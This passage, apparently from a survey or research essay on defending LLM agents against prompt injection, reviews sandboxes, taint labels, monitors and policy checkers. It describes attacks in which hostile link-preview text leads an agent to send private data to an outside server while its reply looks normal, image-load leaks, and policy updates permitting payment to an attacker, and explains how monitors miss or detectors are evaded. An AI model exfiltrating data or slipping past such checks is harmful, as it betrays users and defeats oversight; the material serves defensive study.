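An agent that operates a web browser poses the opposite problem, because its tool calls contain too little information. A call may specify only a click at a screen position. Depending on the page, that click could open the summary, save it as a draft or send it to the stranger, and a rule about clicks would apply equally to all three.

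The HTTP requests that a browser sends to web servers usually show what an agent is doing, so ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents from Christodorescu and colleagues, applies its rules to those requests. For example, a request to send an email has to include the recipient, whatever the agent clicked to produce it. But ceLLMate needs website developers to describe what their requests do, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to turn a user's task into rules about HTTP requests.

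Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Egress* that merely reading hostile text in automatic link previews usually made a small agent send private data to an outside server. The agent's reply to the user almost always looked normal, so a monitor that checks only the reply would miss nearly all of these leaks.

Lan and colleagues compared several defences in 30 runs each. With a system prompt that told the model to ignore instructions from web pages, 20 of the 30 attacks still succeeded. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak because the attacker's domain wasn't on it. Filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also stopped every leak, but they expect that attackers could get around these filters.

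Domain lists have gaps too, since an attacker may control part of a permitted site. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest checking each request's final destination, looking for leaks spread across several requests, and limiting the number of requests per session. They also propose, but have not tested, taint tracking with link previews as a source and the arguments of network requests as a sink. The taint label would show where an outgoing request came from even if its contents looked harmless. Previews would need a label even though no tool call fetches them, because the software creates them before the model does anything.

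The program that displays the agent's reply also needs a check. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that leaked conversations from a chat app when the app loaded an image. The agent made no tool call at that point, so a monitor on its tools had nothing to inspect. In response, the developers made the app check addresses before connecting to them.

### An alarm after the email has gone

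If a monitor recognises the theft of the salary list just after the email tool has sent it, a rollback like SafeHarness's can restore files but can't retrieve the list from the stranger. Restoring a file may also come too late if someone has already used the wrong figures in it.

A monitor's detection rate can therefore overstate how much harm it prevents. Suppose a monitor checks each step after it has run, and has an independent 80% chance of flagging each of the two hostile steps (opening the list and sending it). It flags at least one step in 1 − 0.2² = 96% of attacks, but prevents the theft in only 80%, because it must flag the first step before the list is sent. If it never flags opening a file because that step looks harmless, it detects 80% of the thefts and prevents none.

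A fair test should count only alarms raised before the first irreversible action. The AgentDojo test of AlignmentCheck, for example, didn't separate these from later alarms.

If permissions tighten only after an alarm, even a monitor that checks calls before they run can be too late, because a single email it misses can do the damage. Tools whose effects the user can't undo therefore need narrow rules from the start, such as allowing email only to Dana's address.

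Software can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the mail program held each outgoing message for ten minutes, a slow monitor could finish its analysis and cancel the email to the stranger. Dana would get her summary ten minutes late, which hardly matters, but the delay would be a nuisance in a fast exchange of messages. It also wouldn't help against an attack the monitor never detects.

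### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers who adapt to a published detector have often defeated it (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues; Ma, Li and colleagues). Limited tests, such as the single rewrite allowed against SIEVE, can't rule out that an adaptive attacker would succeed.

Label rules depend on where text came from, so an attacker can't evade them by rewording an injection, as they might with a detector that has to judge each version separately. If the attacker rewrites an email a hundred times, every version still comes from an unknown sender and gets the same untrusted label. A rule that bars untrusted data from choosing a recipient blocks all of them.

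Some evidence suggests that rules outside the model hold up better than detectors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks calls against a policy instead of labels. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the attack was a single handwritten template, and the paper calls the contrast with detectors "suggestive, not conclusive". Progent also cut the share of office tasks the agent completed from 56.3% to 28.5%.

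Label rules rely on other assumptions, and an attacker can look for places where these are false:

- **The first labels are correct.** If a tool marks a stranger's text as trusted, the rule lets it through.
- **Every route passes through the check.** A link preview or an image in a reply may not.
- **Labels stay with the data.** A summary or a memory file can drop them.
- **The policy forbids the harmful action.** A false claim in the body of the email to Dana may break no rule.
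- **Untrusted text can't change the policy.** This also requires that any code or person endorsing data makes the right decision.

Progent doesn't always meet the last condition, because it can update its policy from tool results. In the rent example, Fei and colleagues found that even before compaction, such an update permitted a payment to the attacker's account in eight of 80 sessions. Progent then correctly enforced a policy that hostile text had influenced.

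When one of these assumptions fails, the attack can work every time, whereas a detector might still catch some attempts. But once an administrator fixes the wrong label or unchecked route, an attacker can't exploit it again by rewording the email.
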